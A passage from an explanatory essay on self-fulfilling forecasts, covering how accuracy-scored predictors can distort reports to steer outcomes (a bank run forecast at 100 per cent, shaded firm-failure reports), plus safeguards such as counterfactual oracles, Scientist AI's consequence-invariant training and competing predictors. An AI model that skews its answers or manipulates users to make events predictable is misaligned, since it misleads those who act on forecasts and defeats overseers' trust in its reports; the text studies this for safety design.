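He uses existing learning algorithms, including one called K29. For each number it could announce next, K29 adds up its past errors, giving more weight to cases in which it announced a similar number. A positive total means that outcomes have tended to be higher than forecasts near that number, and a negative total means that they have tended to be lower. K29 announces a number whose total is zero. If there is none, it announces 100 per cent when the totals are all positive and 0 when they are all negative.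 The final predictor picks at random among the forecasting rules that the algorithm used while learning. Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the remaining error, which is about as fast as anyone can learn the frequency of an isolated event.

The outcomes match the forecasts only on average, both overall and in any group of cases that the designers chose to check. A forecaster can meet this standard and still be useless. In the earlier example, officials order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of an outbreak is above one half. A forecaster could toss a coin in each town and announce either 50 or 50.1 per cent. Only the towns that hear 50.1 per cent act and escape an outbreak, so the coin decides which towns fall ill. About half the towns have outbreaks, so her record looks excellent to anyone who treats the two numbers as practically the same. Perdomo's guarantee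 permits this because his checks must vary smoothly with the forecast.

In Perdomo's milder example, the chance of an event is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who mixes 50 per cent with a number just above it passes all the smooth checks, but her expected squared error is about 0.25. If she announced 0 instead, the event would happen 1 per cent of the time and her expected squared error would be 0.01. Announcing 100 would do equally well. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such a world should steer outcomes as well as match them. But 0 and 100 score equally well on his measure of accuracy even if the event is a bank run, where the difference matters to depositors.

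### Why predictable outcomes earn better scores

If a forecaster reports p and the true probability is then q, her expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the error in her forecast. The second is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecast is exactly right, and it is largest when q is one half. Boeken and colleagues use this split to explain why forecasters gain by moving people towards easier problems. When the target is isolated, q is fixed and her report affects only the first term. When the target is reflexive, she can improve her score both by forecasting q more accurately and by pushing q towards 0 or 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first method learning and the second steering.

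Suppose that announcing a probability of 0.5 for an event makes its probability 0.5, and announcing 0.99 makes it 0.99. Both forecasts are correct, but the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after the first and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 after the second. A predictor that seeks a good score will therefore announce 0.99, regardless of whether the event is good or bad, such as a peace treaty or a war.

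The newspaper's bank shows that an incorrect forecast can have the best expected score. The self-consistent forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent have expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. If the newspaper announces 100 per cent, the chance of a run becomes 94.6 per cent and the expected squared error is 0.054, the lowest for any forecast. The best low forecast, about 3 per cent, gives 0.078. An AI that minimised expected squared error would therefore announce 100 per cent. Its forecast would be more than five percentage points too high, and it would make a run more likely than any correct forecast would.

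### A small leak on one question

The bank's reaction function is steep, and most forecasts have far less influence. To see how the distortion depends on the amount of influence, take an event whose probability would be 0.4 if the forecaster reported 0.4, and let s be the slope of the reaction function (the α of the earlier model). After a report of p, the true probability is

q = 0.4 + s(p − 0.4).

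The honest report is 0.4 for any slope below 1, because it is the only self-consistent one. To find the report with the smallest expected squared error, substitute q into the formula above and set the derivative with respect to p to zero. For slopes up to about 0.44, this gives

p = (0.8(1 − s) − s) / (2 − 4s).

For steeper slopes, the best report is zero. The last column of the table shows how much the best report reduces the expected squared error from the honest report's 0.24.

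| Slope s | Best-scoring report | True probability afterwards | Error of the report | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.394 | 0.400 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.2 | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.027 | 0.0007 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.120 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.040 |

With a slope of 0.05, the report is wrong by half a percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice or mind. The forecaster gains so little from this error that a real training process might never find it. With a slope of 0.4, she halves her report and is wrong by 12 percentage points.

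If a forecaster's report affects the event at all, she can gain by distorting it slightly, unless her honest report is exactly one half. Moving the report a small distance d from the honest one adds a penalty for forecast error proportional to d², while the gain from making the event more predictable is proportional to d, so the gain is larger when d is small enough. At one half, a small move in either direction gains nothing of order d. She then has no reason to move if the event's probability shifts by less than half as much as her report.

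For the squared fine, the error of the best report equals the slope times the report's distance from one half, unless that report is 0 or 1. With a slope of 0.4 and a report of 0.2, the error is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, as in the table. The error therefore never exceeds half the slope, so with a slope of 0.02 a forecaster would be wrong by at most one percentage point.

### What a different fine can and can't do

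Oesterheld and colleagues show that changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. For every proper scoring rule, they find a reaction function that has one self-consistent forecast but gives a better score to some other forecast. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at the edge of the possible range.

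The report's distance from the truth is provably at most the slope times a number that depends on the scoring rule. If the slope is below 1, the report's distance from the self-consistent forecast is at most this bound divided by one minus the slope. The second bound is looser because a false report moves the truth towards itself. In the table, a slope of 0.4 leaves the report 0.12 from the truth but 0.2 from the self-consistent forecast.

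For a question with two outcomes, a designer who knows the maximum slope can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as she likes, but the rule must penalize mistakes far more at some probabilities than at others. With a maximum slope of 0.2 and an exponential rule of the kind Oesterheld and colleagues use, keeping the error within one percentage point requires penalizing a small mistake near two-thirds about 28 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. Keeping it within a tenth of a point raises the ratio to about 300 trillion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every rule with such a guarantee, the penalties grow exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks. An AI trained this way might predict badly wherever mistakes were penalized lightly, and nobody could sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars near two-thirds and a few cents near one half.

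With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule, however impractical, can make the error arbitrarily small. For any such rule, some reaction function within the permitted slope makes the best-scoring report wrong by at least a certain amount, and for small slopes that amount shrinks only in proportion to the slope. Most questions about elections, prices or wars have more than two possible outcomes, so the only dependable way to reduce the error in forecasting them is to reduce the forecast's influence.

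In simulations with the squared fine, two outcomes and straight-line reaction functions, the worst error matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of 0.5. Above that it fell, because the outcome followed the forecast more closely. Oesterheld and colleagues then generated 1,000 random reaction functions for questions with five outcomes, of which 948 gave a result in time. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to putting one outcome 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. The distance was below 0.042 in a quarter of cases and above 0.138 in another quarter. However, outcomes in these simulations responded strongly to forecasts. The line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to the results implies an average slope of about 0.56, so the results are a better guide to bank runs than to weather, where few forecasts will ever have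 that much influence.

Boeken and colleagues prove another impossibility result that applies even to conditional forecasts. Suppose each action leads to an outcome with a fixed probability, so the forecast affects the outcome only by influencing which action people take. Suppose also that an ordinary scoring rule gives a correct forecast of an easy target a better score than a correct forecast of a hard one, and gives some false forecast of the easy target a score between the two. That rule cannot be proper for every way people might choose their actions.

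The proof relies on people whose choices give honest forecasters worse scores. For example, a company might have two possible projects, with 50 and 10 per cent chances of success. It picks the 50 per cent project if the forecast for the other is within a point of the truth, and otherwise picks the 10 per cent project. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. If she says 15 per cent instead of 10, the company picks the less promising project and her expected squared error falls to 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0925. Unlike in the advertising example, where she lied only about the campaign the company rejected, her false forecast here is for the project it chooses.

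Few companies choose like this. The theorem shows that no ordinary rule works for all audiences, so whoever designs the fine must either know something about how people will use the forecast or measure more than one outcome.

### How small influences build up

A slope of 0.05 on one question may still matter, because a powerful predictor would answer many questions and some of the answers would affect the same things. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a driver's journey time depends heavily on the recommendations a navigation app gives to other drivers. Someone who changed one recommendation at a time would find almost no effect on anyone's journey and might wrongly conclude that journey times were isolated from the app.

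Suppose a predictor reports the chance of failure for each of 400 firms in one region. Each firm's chance is 0.4 if all the reports are 0.4. Lowering one report by ten percentage points encourages lenders a little and lowers every firm's chance by 0.01 percentage points, so the slope for a single report is 0.001. A predictor that minimised the fine on each firm separately would report 0.3999. But a predictor that minimised the total fine would include each report's effect on all 400 firms. The combined slope is 400 × 0.001 = 0.4, and the table gives 0.2 as the best report for that slope. If the predictor reported 0.2 for every firm, each firm's true chance of failure would be 0.32. Fewer firms would fail, but lenders would think them much safer than they were. If the chances had started at 0.6, the same incentive would have produced more failures.

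Influence can also accumulate over time. Suppose that, for the event with a slope of 0.05, the forecaster issues a new report every day and minimises only that day's fine. Suppose too that each day's true probability becomes the next day's starting point, as might happen with public confidence in a bank. Her first report lowers the probability by less than three hundredths of a percentage point. The next day she starts from a slightly lower probability and shades her report slightly more. The probability's distance from one half grows by about 0.28 per cent a day, so the probability falls from 40 to 20 per cent in about 400 days and reaches 10 per cent after about 500.

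This drift depends on the influence persisting. If other forces close a tenth of the gap back to 40 per cent each day, the probability settles at about 39.7 per cent. A small influence on beliefs, habits or institutions, which can last for years, is therefore more worrying than a small influence on a river's level, which next month's rain will erase.

A predictor can also use one answer to make another question easier. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, jams on Route A are hard to predict, so the forecaster falsely warns of a terrible one there. Drivers take Route B, where traffic is easier to predict, and nobody finds out that Route A would have been clear.

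A predictor's influence over one target can also corrupt its forecasts of isolated targets. Suppose the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and a predictor must forecast both the rain and whether a station car park will fill. If it honestly forecasts a 50 per cent chance of rain, half the commuters who might cycle do so, and the car park has a 50 per cent chance of filling. If it forecasts 60 per cent, more of them drive, and the car park's chance of filling rises to 80 per cent.

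| Announced chance of rain | Expected squared error on rain | Expected squared error on the car park, if correctly forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The predictor scores better by exaggerating the chance of rain, although no forecast can change the rain. Listing a question as an isolated target therefore doesn't ensure an honest answer if the same system is also scored on reflexive questions. The list works only if it includes every question that counts towards the system's score, or if the answers to listed questions don't affect any unlisted ones.

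### Only systems selected for their score after release

These incentives apply only when somebody selects a system for its score after release, whether by training that rewards it for the effects of its own forecasts or by keeping whichever version has the best record. A model that learned only from events before its first forecast, and that nobody later adjusted or chose by its results, has had no opportunity to gain from influencing events. It may be wrong about targets that its forecasts can move, but it has no incentive to err in the direction that makes the world more predictable.

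A predictor can be trained on outcomes that its forecasts affected without being rewarded for steering them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures that treat the latest outcome as fixed while choosing the next forecast. In the example with a slope of 0.4, suppose the first report is 20 per cent. The true probability is then 32 per cent, so the next report is 32, followed by 36.8, 38.7 and so on towards 40. Each round leaves four-tenths of the previous gap, and the procedure never moves the report back towards 20 per cent, even though that report would score better. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* examines the same idea as a training technique, in which the training program works out how to improve the forecast as though the outcome were a constant.

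If such procedures settle, they end at self-consistent forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions that guarantee repeated retraining will settle, mainly that the data respond only weakly to the model. A hospital could easily violate that condition. Suppose 40 per cent of a group of patients return within a month if they get no follow-up care, but only 10 per cent return if they get it, and the hospital provides it to anyone whose predicted risk is above 25 per cent. The first model predicts 40 per cent, so the patients get the care and 10 per cent return. The retrained model predicts 10 per cent, so the care stops and 40 per cent return. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that naive updating can degrade models in this way, and notes that in healthcare even an accurate model can have unwanted effects.

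When retraining does converge, the starting point can determine which self-consistent forecast it reaches, as in the example of the newspaper and the bank. The procedure isn't biased towards safer forecasts or better-scoring ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI trained this way could be safer than one that maximises its score.

A company can undo that advantage without changing the training. Suppose it trains two copies of a predictor from different starting points. One settles on a forecast of 0.5 and the other on 0.99, and each forecast comes true when announced. Neither copy has learned to steer, but if the company compares their records after a year and keeps the one with the smaller errors, it will keep the copy that announces 0.99.

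## What this means for AI systems that only predict

A company that keeps whichever predictor has the best record may end up with one that makes its own forecasts come true. Some proposals for prediction-only AI try to prevent this by restricting the system to targets that its forecasts cannot change. Others score it only on answers that nobody has read, which isolates the target for that one question. The most recent proposals assume that answers will change their targets, and try to ensure that the system gains nothing from the change.

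### Predictors confined to a physical domain

The simplest design is a system that forecasts only physical quantities, such as rainfall, river levels and orbits. If all these quantities are isolated, its developers can safely retrain it on last year's outcomes and keep the version with the best record, because no version could have improved its record by influencing events. This argument holds for most weather models today, since cloud seeding changes snowfall very little.

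The safety case weakens as the system's users become more capable, even if nobody alters the system. Suppose a developer keeps the most accurate of several river models each year. While the dam's operators follow a fixed manual, this selects for good hydrology. Once they follow the forecast, a model can also score well by issuing forecasts that lead them to hold the river at an easily predicted level. Improving the model makes operators start following the forecast sooner, as better forecasts did at Lake Mendocino, so the safety case is least reliable for the most powerful predictors.

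The developer can restore isolation by no longer scoring the model on rivers, but only if she notices the change in time. If she overlooks even one target that the model's predictions affect, its predictions of other targets can become unreliable too. For example, a model scored on both the rain and how full a station car park is can raise its total score by misreporting the rain, if its rain forecast affects how many people drive to the station.

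If an oracle picks its answer from a short list, the answer can influence the outcome a little more and the question can still be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a question "top answer preserving" if giving an answer does not change which answer is best. Suppose the oracle must name the share that will rise most next week. If it gave no answer, share A would rise 5 per cent, B 4 and C 1. If an endorsement adds half a percentage point, A is the only right answer, even though naming a share changes its price. If an endorsement adds three points, B rises 7 per cent when named, which is more than A's 5. Both A and B are then right answers, and the oracle's choice decides which share rises most. People therefore need to know roughly how strong the endorsement will be to judge whether a question is safe.

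### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, creates isolation by hiding a few answers at random. One round goes as follows:

1. People ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit in three months' time.
2. The oracle writes its answer.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure might be 1 in 100.
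4. If the answer survives, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system keeps a private copy, waits three months, compares it with the actual profit and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle answers before the draw, so

expected reward = P(erased) × expected score if erased.

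An answer that nobody reads cannot affect the profit, so the target is isolated in every round in which the oracle is scored. Under a proper scoring rule, the oracle does best by reporting the profit it expects if nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by tricking readers, because its reward is always zero when someone reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. The profits ran from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. When people did see it, a company earned 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. By the formula, even a network with no error on erased answers would have a root-mean-square error of about 4.4 on published ones. The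 self-consistent forecast for the company in the example was 10.5, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

Heitzig objects that people who have read such an answer no longer live in the world it describes. This objection applies only when the answer affects the outcome, so it doesn't apply to a question about an eclipse. Even when the answer does affect the outcome, it has some use. People who learn that a river would crest at 10 metres if nobody saw the forecast know what they need to prevent, but they still don't know what crest to expect.

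Erasing an answer isolates the target only if people don't get the same information another way. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in an online post on oracles, expect that in practice people would rephrase the question and ask it repeatedly.

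They also point out that rival companies might each own a counterfactual oracle. If one company erases its answer, the public can still read the other's. Suppose one oracle forecasts a profit of 6 for the company in the experiment. The other predicts a world that has read this forecast, and arrives at 7.8. The first then predicts a world that has read 7.8, which gives 8.88, and the sequence continues towards 10.5. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer, yet together they reach a self-consistent forecast. For a target like the newspaper's bank, they could settle on a 90 per cent chance of a run. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that an oracle could remain the only one, since building one is evidence that people could build more.

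Erasure also makes training slow. If the draw erases one answer in 100, a thousand training examples take about 100,000 questions, and an example about the next decade takes ten years. The automated scorer must be secure as well, because a system that could corrupt it would earn rewards without predicting anything.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to work without isolated targets. Its central component is a predictor that learns from a fixed set of records, most of which report what somebody said, with the source and date. For example, the record that a Flat Earth website made a certain claim in 2025 is true even though the claim is false. The predictor can learn from the record without treating the claim as true, and is less likely to imitate whoever made it. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from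 the records and a broad starting assumption about how the world works.

Under consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward a predictor for the effects of its answers, or choose among saved versions by comparing their accuracy after release. A company would break this rule if it compared the accuracy of two copies a year after release and kept the one that gave 0.99 as its answer. Developers can add later events to the records for a future predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

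Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the published forecast for a step to the right is between 25 and 75 per cent, the chance of that step equals the forecast, so every forecast in this range is self-consistent. A predictor built to bring the marker to position 10 could publish 75 per cent whenever the marker was left of 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was right of 10. Starting from zero, the marker would reach 10 after about 20 steps and stay nearby, and every forecast along the way would be correct.

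Their formal condition uses symmetry to rule out such steering. Left and right are interchangeable in the marker's world, so if the predictor publishes 75 per cent at position 5, it must publish 25 per cent at position −5. Steering towards 10 would require publishing 75 per cent at both positions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal.

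The mirror symmetry does not rule out every kind of steering. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a predictor could steer the marker towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. It could also publish 75 per cent everywhere to the right of zero and 25 per cent everywhere to the left, which would make the steps easier to predict. A preference for predictability does not favour left or right, so the symmetry does not rule it out. Preventing it depends on the separate ban on rewarding consequences.

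The predictor still has to predict the effects of its own answers. During training it learns to answer questions such as "If the system published 30 per cent, how likely would a run on the bank be?" Because the published number counts as an intervention, it can change the predictor's estimate of what depositors will do next, but not of how sound the bank was beforehand. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. If the newspaper prints 10 per cent, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had printed 90. Bengio and colleagues suggest running small experiments with self-fulfilling forecasts and adding the results to the records, but people in an experiment may behave differently from depositors who could lose their savings.

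Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group untrained predictors by level of error and consider the share of each group that is dangerous. The probability is at most the largest such share times the largest factor by which training can increase the share in any group. If the largest share were one in a trillion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

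Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harm requires it to let through 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The real chance could be much larger, since a predictor that underestimated one style of manipulation might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason.

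They also list several things they have not established. Nobody can compute either quantity in the theorem, and tests could show that the dangerous share is too large but could not certify that it is small. The records may not contain enough information for even an ideal predictor to recognise every hazard. The argument covers a single predictor and leaves out interactions between predictors, hostile queries, and agents that people build around the predictor. Limiting the harm from each answer does not by itself limit the total, since ten answers that each double the odds of harm could together raise them about a thousandfold. Parts of the design, including the program that would label the records, so far exist only as requirements.

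### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

In Scientist AI, ordinary code around the predictor, not the predictor itself, chooses which forecast to publish. The code queries the predictor about what would follow from publishing each possible forecast, and looks for one that would still be correct after publication. For the newspaper's bank, it would find three such forecasts, 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Bengio and colleagues require the code to choose among them by an explicit, audited rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

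If no forecast is self-consistent, the code may publish the one that comes closest. In the social-distancing example, that forecast is 50 per cent, which is wrong by 50 percentage points, so a conditional forecast would serve officials better.

Putting the search into readable code lets people see why the system published one forecast and not another. However, someone still has to write the rule that selects the forecast, so the design shifts the choice to whoever writes that rule.

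Heitzig tries to remove the system's choice by having it publish a set of probabilities instead of a single number. In his example of a founder and her start-up, announcing a 10, 80 or 90 per cent chance of success would make that figure correct. The 80 is unstable, because any slightly different announcement leads away from it. If the system declined to answer, the chance would be 40 per cent.

His rule is to report the smallest set that stays correct however readers narrow it down. The set must contain 40 per cent, the chance if no answer is given. Readers might then settle on 40, which would lower the chance to 31, so the set must contain 31 too. In the same way, 31 leads to 23, 23 leads to 17, and so on towards 10. If the answer has to be an interval, the smallest one that works is 10 to 40 per cent. For an isolated target, the chance is the same whatever is announced, so the set shrinks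 to one number.

The system has no choice to make here, but its designers choose the rule that determines its answer. Heitzig also offers an even-handed rule, under which the set must include every self-consistent forecast, which gives a range of 10 to 90 per cent. By the formula in his example, the start-up's chance of success is about 22 per cent after the narrower answer and 41 per cent after the wider one, so the designers' choice of rule can nearly double it.

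The example of the newspaper and the bank shows how much rules can differ. The table is based on the assumptions that the chance of a run would be 30 per cent if the paper printed nothing, and that printing a range has an effect somewhere between the effects of printing the individual numbers in it.

| Rule | What the newspaper prints |
|---|---|
| Self-consistent forecast with the lowest chance of a run | 10% |
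| Self-consistent forecast nearest to 50% | 60% |
| Self-consistent forecast with the smallest expected squared error | 10% or 90%, which tie |
| Smallest interval that stays correct | 10% to 30% |
| Smallest such interval with every self-consistent forecast | 10% to 90% |

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that commits least about the future, so that the choice doesn't depend on the forecast's consequences. This rule can still lead to bad outcomes. If the forecast that commits least is the one nearest to 50 per cent, the newspaper would print 60 per cent, and a run would be more likely than not.

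Defenders of explicit rules can reply that people can debate a written rule before the newspaper prints anything, whereas they may never discover a preference hidden in a neural network. This reply works well for a bank, since nearly everyone wants to avoid a run. It is weaker for an election with two self-consistent forecasts that favour different candidates. Any rule that picks one forecast helps a candidate, so the fairest course may be to publish both or neither.

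### Predictors scored against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) removes the reward for steering by making predictors compete. Each predictor forecasts the result of every available action. With two predictors, each one's score is its accuracy minus its rival's. If one steers people towards an action whose result is easier to predict, its rival's task becomes easier too, so the steering predictor gains no advantage.

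In the earlier advertising example, television had a 50 per cent chance of success and newspapers had a 25 per cent chance. A lone forecaster reduced her fine by claiming that television had only a 20 per cent chance. Suppose she now has an honest rival, and the company believes the more favourable forecast for each campaign.

| Her forecasts (television, newspapers) | Company's choice | Her expected fine | Rival's expected fine |
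|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% (honest) | Television | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20%, 25% | Television | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 90% | Newspapers | 0.61 | 0.19 |

Both lies leave her worse off than her rival. If both forecasters claimed 20 per cent for television, either could switch to the honest 50, cause the company to choose television, and win by 0.09. Hudson proves that the company ends up with its best action in every equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only her own answers. No other kind of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee this, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

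Hudson tested the idea on a toy problem with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences tended to choose the actions with the most attractive forecasts. Hudson deliberately rewarded models during training for influencing that choice.

Without competition, the models became the most accurate about the action the user chose, because they steered the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept rising.

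Another experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model removed the steering faster and more thoroughly than ending the reward for it. Competition against an identical copy did about as well as ending the reward. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the more accurate version gains when the user chooses an action on which the two versions disagree.

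The main proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and nobody has shown that the results hold for real data. These forecasts, like other conditional forecasts, must also affect outcomes only through the chosen action. This is more plausible for a company choosing between two campaigns than for a newspaper whose readers each decide for themselves.

### Self-fulfilling answers that nobody trained for

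Removing the reward for steering may not prevent it. A capable system could work out from general knowledge that a certain forecast would make itself true, even if its training never included such a case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future errors has an incentive to control events and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

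Training on past records might or might not produce that goal. Hudson and Treutlein observe that such records contain no cases in which the system's own forecast affected the outcome. A predictor that ignores the effects of its answers would therefore do as well in training as one that considers them when choosing an answer, and the difference would appear only after release. They think a predictor that ignores all its effects is the safest kind, but that it is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely. They are somewhat more hopeful that training will produce systems that treat each question separately, which would at least stop a system from using one answer to make the next question easier.

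Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can predict that an answer would be self-fulfilling without having any reason to choose it. The predictor in Scientist AI has to determine which forecasts would come true, because the outer code queries it for this. It would become dangerous only by misreporting effects in a coordinated way, and training penalises misreporting as error. This answers the worry that knowledge alone leads to steering. The reply is less convincing for a goal that arises by accident and affects only a few important answers, because such a goal would barely change the total error. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words, and they rely on such goals being rare.

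Selection can also happen outside the developer's control. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that could favour steering. A developer might follow every rule of consequence-invariant training and never compare its predictors' records after release, but customers could still compare records and switch to a rival whose forecasts come true more often. Customers could avoid rewarding steering by judging predictors only on isolated targets, where a predictor's influence cannot improve its record.

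### Steering and merely having effects

Even if all these safeguards worked, honest forecasts would still change the world through their readers. A predictor steers only when it gives an answer because of the effects that answer will have, not whenever people act on what it says. For example, a system is steering if it announces a 100 per cent chance of a bank run because this gives the best expected score. A system that simply calculates how fast a gas will destroy ozone is not steering, though its answer may lead governments to ban the gas.

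One forecast is rarely enough to tell which of these has happened, but a system that steers events to improve its score leaves a pattern over many forecasts. Its errors make events more predictable, and they are larger when people react more strongly to the forecasts. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.4, the best-scoring report was 12 percentage points too low. Over about 60 similar forecasts, an average error of that size would be twice its standard deviation. With a slope of 0.05, the error was half a point, and an auditor would need about 34,000 forecasts to reach the same ratio.

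This test fails if the system steers by choosing among self-consistent forecasts, as with the marker that moves to position 10, because such a system makes no errors. To detect this steering, an auditor must also know which other forecasts would have come true. The outer code in Scientist AI can list those forecasts, provided the predictor's answers about its own effects are accurate. If a system outputs only a single number, the auditor has no other forecasts to compare it with.

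A predictor that does not steer can still have large and harmful effects. If a newspaper covered 1,000 banks like the one in the example, printing a 90 per cent chance of a run for each would lead to about 900 runs, and printing 10 per cent would lead to about 100. Both sets of forecasts would be correct. Training the predictor to be indifferent does not determine which set is printed, so the people who choose the publication rule are responsible for the difference of about 800 runs.
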